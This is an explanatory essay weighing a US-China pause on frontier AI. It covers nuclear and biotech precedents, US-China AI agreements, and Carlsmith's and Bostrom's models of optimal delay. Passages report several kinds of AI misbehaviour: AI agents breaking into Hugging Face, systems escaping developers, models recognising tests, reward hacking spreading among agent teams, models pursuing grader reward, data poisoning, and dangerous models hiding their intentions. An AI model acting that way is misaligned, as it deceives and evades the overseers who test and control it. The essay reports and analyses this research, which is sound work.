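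On these assumptions, an American stop of 12 months would delay the world's most capable models by three to nine months. So it would gain some time, contrary to the objection, but the United States would lose its lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous, and a lead of three to six months is too short to provide that. The United States could instead stop for one to three months as an opening move towards China, and resume if China did not respond, as Irving suggests that a company might do with its rivals.

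Theft could shorten the American lead over China faster than any pause. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, Chinese companies are about six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind a year later, after stealing an American model. During a pause, finished models that American companies were holding back would be an obvious target.

Abu Baker has also suggested that AI researchers strike for two weeks to a month until politicians make progress on a pause. The strike would ideally include China, but Abu Baker is unsure how hard it would be to get Chinese employees to join.

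### Would the less careful side be in front?

Americans who make this objection usually assume that China is the less careful side. The Carnegie Endowment gives reasons to doubt this. Over four years, China has introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, including compulsory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the United States may now lead in tests and safeguards for the most serious dangers, but the next advance could just as well come from China.

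Much of China's testing checks for politically forbidden content, which reveals little about whether a model would escape human control. Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models, and nobody can take back a downloaded model that turns out to be dangerous. Bessent has linked "dangerous" Chinese models to cyberattacks. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company, one of those that an American pause is supposed to keep ahead of less careful rivals.

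How much it matters if a pause hands the lead to a less careful company depends on how hard alignment is. If a careful company has a good chance of controlling a superintelligence and a careless one has little, handing over the lead could be a serious mistake. If neither has any method for controlling one, as Yudkowsky believes, handing over the lead changes only who causes the disaster.

### Have rivals ever held back?

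The United States and the Soviet Union restrained their weapons programs several times during the Cold War, with mixed results. In 1958 they and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The next month it set off the largest bomb ever exploded. Critics of a pause can cite this as a strong example of a rival using the time to prepare.

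But restraint by one side also led to an agreement. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. Less than two months later, the three countries signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. They left out underground tests largely because they could not agree on how to check for them. It took until 1988 for American and Soviet scientists to measure nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, in the Joint Verification Experiment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping later arms control agreements.

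The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. Rival states still make nuclear deals. In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced agreements on nuclear risks despite their divisions over Ukraine, Iran and trade, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

Nuclear arms control is weaker support for a halt to AI than it first appears, because the superpowers limited their arsenals only after each could already destroy the other and another thousand warheads would have added little. Each better AI model may add to a country's power, so there may be no point at which countries would be comfortable stopping.

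Biological weapons are a closer match, since the two sides promised to give them up entirely. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, before any treaty existed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, the same distrust that makes restraint fail in the game above.

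The American decision was still a good one. The United States paused selectively while facing an untrustworthy rival, and it lost little because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up frontier AI would have no such substitute if AI turned out to be the decisive weapon.

Scientists have also paused on their own. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different organisms. They feared making a dangerous microbe by accident. Researchers largely complied, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. But the pause lasted less than a year, few people did such experiments, and no industry yet had money to lose. The secret Soviet programme later used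 the new methods to alter germs for weapons.

Work on some technologies has stopped for much longer. No company began building a new nuclear power plant in the United States between 1978 and 2013, because regulation, rising costs and public fear made new plants unattractive to build. France, South Korea and China carried on, but most of the reactors they built descend from designs of the 1950s and 1960s. The stop in the leading country may have slowed progress elsewhere, and by the argument about copying, the same would happen with AI. As far as anyone knows, no country has tried to clone its best soldiers. A Chinese court sent the scientist He Jiankui to prison for three years after he announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, although China could have treated his work as a lead over the West.

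These cases show that rivals sometimes hold back, but they are less encouraging about technologies that promise decisive power. States gave up technologies that looked repulsive, unprofitable or of little military use, and they limited nuclear weapons jointly, mostly where each could see what the other was doing. It is hard to find a state that gave up, for decades, something it believed would let it dominate its rivals. If leaders keep seeing AI that way, the precedents favour sceptics of a pause, but there is no close precedent for how leaders would act if they came to see AI as a weapon that would also kill whoever built it.

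### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI several times in 2026. Their May talks in Beijing ended with nothing signed, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), written before they met again. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials from the two countries had held a dialogue on AI by late September, even while Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

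Xi's state visit to Washington that month produced the first written results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House published almost the same text. It also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

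The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned the agreement.

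| Subject | What the United States said | What China said | Did both put it in writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | Next exchange by November | Next exchange in November | Yes |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed | Yes |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Agreed, according to Bessent | AI in general should stay under human control | No |
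| Wider safeguards (November) | Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed | The two countries should coordinate on security risks | No |
| Limits on training or on the pace of development | No agreement announced | No agreement announced | No |

The written items leave a lot unspecified. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding does go further than a November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command and control, which *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National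 Laboratories, 2025) had proposed to build on.

Both governments also kept competing. The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead. Beijing may see export controls as a pause that Washington imposes on China but not on itself. The controls lengthen the American lead, so the United States could slow down more without losing it, but they also make it harder for China to believe that the United States would slow down.

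Experts disagree about what the US-China dialogue on AI should achieve. In Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the former Biden official Chris McGuire wants agreements that would limit China's development of AI and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings objects that this treats the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could instead use it to define red lines and manage crises.

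Managing crises could affect what each government believes about the danger and about its rival, though it would not stop anyone from racing. Whether a joint pause is possible depends on those beliefs. If an American or Chinese AI system escapes its developers again and the government responsible promptly tells the other what happened, both will have better evidence of the risk and a little more reason to trust each other. The channel will have made things worse if one of them learns about it from a company's blog post, as European officials did after the attack on Hugging Face. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

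## Would the extra time make AI safer?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop training stronger models, and both kept to the agreement. The pause would be worthwhile only if people used the time to make AI safer, and if waiting did less harm than going ahead.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who is giving only his own views, divides the problem into three factors. Safety progress is the ability to build each new level of AI safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to measure and forecast the danger. Capability restraint is the ability to slow or steer development when safety requires it. A pause is a form of capability restraint. It gives researchers time for safety progress but makes nothing safer by itself, and governments need risk evaluation to decide when to end it.

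### The case for restraint, and its limits

If developers build the next generation of AI before they know how to make it safe, they may not get another chance. AI systems could do much of the alignment research, but that would also take time. Some opponents of restraint accept that in some realistic cases humanity survives only by slowing down. Carlsmith replies that opposing restraint in those cases amounts to planning to die. He wants governments to start building the means to stop AI development, and to use them if the evidence of danger grows.

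He prefers something like the companies' scaling policies to one long pause in which researchers solve alignment once and for all. Each new level of AI would have a safety standard and a realistic way for developers to meet it. He thinks limits on computing power could hold for at least a few years, but he doubts they could hold for decades. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a secret project with 10% of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% would catch up in about four and a half. Methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause, but researchers would still have to do their most important work early.

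Carlsmith also describes how restraint could do more harm than good. He worries most that an international scheme would concentrate power, especially if it moved all development into a single project. Democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states, a danger he thinks people in AI safety have been too unwilling to acknowledge. A clumsy attempt at restraint could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. A pause would also leave people exposed for longer to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

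### Does alignment research need stronger models?

In the 2023 debate on pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make alignment research worse. Engineers improve a complex system by watching how it fails and correcting it, but a pause would have limited researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. As evidence, Belrose pointed to the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose thought this achieved very little and left the field with some misleading ideas.

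That period is an imperfect test because few people worked on alignment then, and they had little money. More recent research is a better test.

Some results did need the strongest models of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which no one could have observed before developers built models able to do so. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. Researchers could not have learned this from models too weak to work in teams.

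Other researchers got results with older or smaller models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behaviour the grader rewarded. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test to about zero. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) needed only small models to show that adding clean data can make poisoned data more dangerous.

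Belrose's objection is therefore much stronger against a long pause starting in 2023 than against one starting now. If nobody had trained anything better than GPT-4, researchers would not have had o3 to study. They now have models that cheat, recognise tests and acquire bad behaviours from each other. MIRI's agreement would let people keep using existing models and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on another 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of that limit, so many experiments could continue. The objection would become stronger again once researchers had learned most of what they could from these models.

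Recent results also weaken some of Belrose's optimism about alignment. Belrose expected training to remove secret plans, because it adjusts weights throughout the network and such plans don't improve the model's score. The o3 study suggests that training can instead lead a model to pursue the score itself. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for an Anthropic research team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", meaning it often changes a model's behaviour only in situations like those in training.

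More time might help researchers fix this, but none of these studies measures how much safer a year of work makes the next generation of AI.

### How many lives would waiting cost?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people should wait to build superintelligence if each year of delay also does harm. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make AI risk a serious subject. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

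His first model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

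The second model allows for delay. Let *p* be the risk if developers launch now, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, *m*₀ the yearly death rate today and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch. The best delay, in years, is

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, the best delay is zero. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5% and *m*₁ at about 0.07%, so the best delay is 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%. After that, more people would die of ordinary causes during another year of waiting than the gain in AI safety would save.

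Carlsmith thinks the annual death rate of 2.5% is far too high and uses 0.75%. The 2.5% comes from dividing one by the 40 years that people have left on average. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day supports Carlsmith's rate, since it amounts to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of 8.3 billion people. In the table, the delays at 2.5% come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and those at 0.75% are calculated with the same formula.

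| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if 2.5% of people die each year | Best delay if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 26 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The lower rate suits a delay of a few years better than one of decades, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. A constant 0.75% would give them another 133 years on average, so the longest delays in the last column are too long. But in the second row, the lower rate lengthens the wait from eight months to many years. Bostrom's finding that the best delays are mostly short therefore depends heavily on an assumption that overstates deaths in the near future.

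The model can also support a very long halt. At a 99% risk, the best choice is never to launch if research never reduces the risk, and to wait about 35 years if the risk falls by 1% a year. Yudkowsky could accept this reasoning and still want a halt, because his estimate of the danger is so high.

### What should count besides years of life?

An average can hide very bad outcomes for most people. Under the first model, a project certain to kill 96% of people would be worthwhile if the survivors lived for 1,400 years, since the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Bostrom adds models in which extra years matter less to someone who already has many, and these usually favour a longer wait. He also considers giving more weight to people who are worse off, which favours a shorter wait because the old and the sick have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch.

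Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares object in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. They recommend preserving the brains of people who die so that later medicine might revive them, and think this gives better odds than a superintelligence that nobody controls. Carlsmith doubts that brain preservation changes the calculation much. Even a 50% chance of revival would at most halve the loss from waiting, and he thinks the real chance is well below that.

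He also thinks it is a glaring omission to ignore future generations. Bostrom once gave them enormous weight, concluding in a 2003 paper that a delay of more than 10 million years could be justified if it reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

The timing formula can be applied to humanity as a whole by replacing the yearly death rate with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, for which Carlsmith suggests 0.1%. If AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 38 years, by which time the risk is just under 1%. This calculation assumes that a safe superintelligence would end all other dangers, an assumption that favours launching early. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that people who cared only about their own survival should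 accept more.

Carlsmith concludes that a delay of at least a few years would probably be worth it if the pause worked well. A year of waiting has to reduce the risk from AI by only about 0.1 to 1 percentage point to make up for the other dangers. But he thinks a pause would not be worthwhile if the risk from AI were small enough or research reduced it slowly enough.

### Should a pause come early or late?

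A year of safety work may achieve more at some stages of AI development than at others. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest after developers build human-level AI but before they release it widely, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. This period of fastest progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress. After several more years, only slow fundamental research would remain. He recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

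This plan requires people to control the system while they study it. If Yudkowsky is right that the first system able to take over will try to, the pause would come too late. The developer also needs either a long enough lead over its rivals to pause or an agreement with them. Someone who expects to have neither control nor time by then has good reason to stop earlier, even though research would be slower.

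Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire at any stage. An exemption for national security might move AI from companies to armies, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. A pause could also cause a recession and make people more hostile to each other. He therefore says his models do not by themselves support any policy.

### Could a pause become permanent?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, part of the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote MIRI's *The Closing Window*) estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal limits that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end. Legislators might intend this from the start, or they might keep extending a temporary pause. For example, Germany suspended part of its nuclear power for three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the suspension became part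 of a plan to close all its reactors.

Barnett's main reason was that nobody knew how to prove an AI system safe, since a dangerous one might hide its intentions. He doubted that companies could provide such proof within decades if the law required it.

Research since then has not produced such a proof, and passing a test is weaker evidence now that models can recognise some tests. Barnett thought the case for catastrophe was too weak to justify a long pause, partly because he saw no strong reason to expect that a model's motives would fail to carry over to new situations. Anthropic's finding that alignment training often generalises poorly counts against his view. These findings therefore strengthen the case for a pause but also make one harder to end.

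Bostrom describes another way a pause might never end. Officials might keep putting off the decision to end it, as a swimmer who dreads cold water may put off getting in day after day. If most officials are healthy and have decades left to live, waiting another year will always look sensible to them, and when they grow old, younger officials will replace them.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, made an economic version of the argument on 30 November. According to this writer on the forum LessWrong, AI advances because chips slowly improve and because investors keep spending more. Chips would go on improving during a pause, but investors could lose confidence quickly and be slow to return. A pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period in which money and interest dry up. The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate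 risk of extinction.

A pause would probably frighten investors, who are paying for growth that it would prevent. But AI lost much of its funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and both times the money came back. This time companies could restart with today's models, chips and published methods. A halt that let them keep selling existing models would also leave them with some income. And a lasting collapse in investment would mean fewer unused chips at the end of the pause, so critics cannot expect both that collapse and a huge overhang.

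In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) more directly rejects the fear that a pause would become permanent, arguing that people are unlikely to forget a technology as valuable as its supporters say it is. She compares the fear to refusing to put out a person who is on fire in case they can never get warm again. Her argument is convincing about a permanent pause but less so about one lasting 20 or 30 years, given that American companies went 35 years without starting a new nuclear plant. A delay that long would matter far more to a 70-year-old than to someone thinking about the next thousand years.

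### What is the time for?

People who want to slow or stop AI have different uses for the time, so they would also end a pause at different points.

| Who | What the time is for | When development could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A science of alignment, perhaps developed by people with enhanced intelligence | When there is "justifiable cause to believe" that a powerful system will not kill everyone |
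| Signatories of the 2025 statement on superintelligence | Scientific agreement and public consent | When there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in" |
| Sanders and Casar | Building a federal department and writing its rules | When the department is fully staffed and has clear rules, though superintelligence would stay illegal |
| Carlsmith | Alignment research, done largely by AI | In steps, when evidence of safety meets a standard that takes the cost of delay into account |
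| Bostrom | Testing and adjusting a nearly finished system | When another year of waiting would cost more lives than it saves |
| Plan A | Alignment research by millions of closely guarded AIs | Gradually under the deal, with superintelligence only after people are very certain that they have solved alignment |

The uses also need different amounts of time. Carlsmith expects enhancing human intelligence to take more than a decade, because scientists would first have to develop the methods and the enhanced people would then have to do the research. Copying human brains into software might be faster with help from AI, but by one estimate fewer than 500 people work directly on it. Since he doubts a pause could last for decades, he would rather use the time to make AI systems safe enough to do alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares would not rely on AI for that work, so they think a pause of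 a few years would leave the main problem unsolved.

The condition in the Sanders-Casar bill is the easiest to check, since anyone can see whether a department has staff and rules. But the department could open before anyone has learned how to align a stronger model. Votes or polls can measure public consent, though voters might reject a safe system or accept a dangerous one. Scientific consensus is a more direct test of safety, but many leading experts work for companies that would profit from resuming development.

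A government can avoid part of this problem at home by giving the decision to a regulator that builds no AI, as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them. Carlsmith thinks this would be much harder between rival countries. An American company might have to show an international body how its next model worked in order to show that it was safe. If some of the body's staff were Chinese, or secretly worked for China, the US government would expect the methods to leak. Secret projects could then use them, which would shorten the time the pause could safely last.

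Governments could share all their methods openly, but the leader would lose its advantage. They could instead approve nothing during the pause, which would protect their secrets but leave no agreed way to end it. Carlsmith hopes that better verification or more neutral evaluators might offer another way. A sealed computer room like the one Cankaya proposes could in principle run agreed safety tests and release only the results. For this to help end a pause, researchers would first need tests that a dangerous model could not recognise and deliberately pass.
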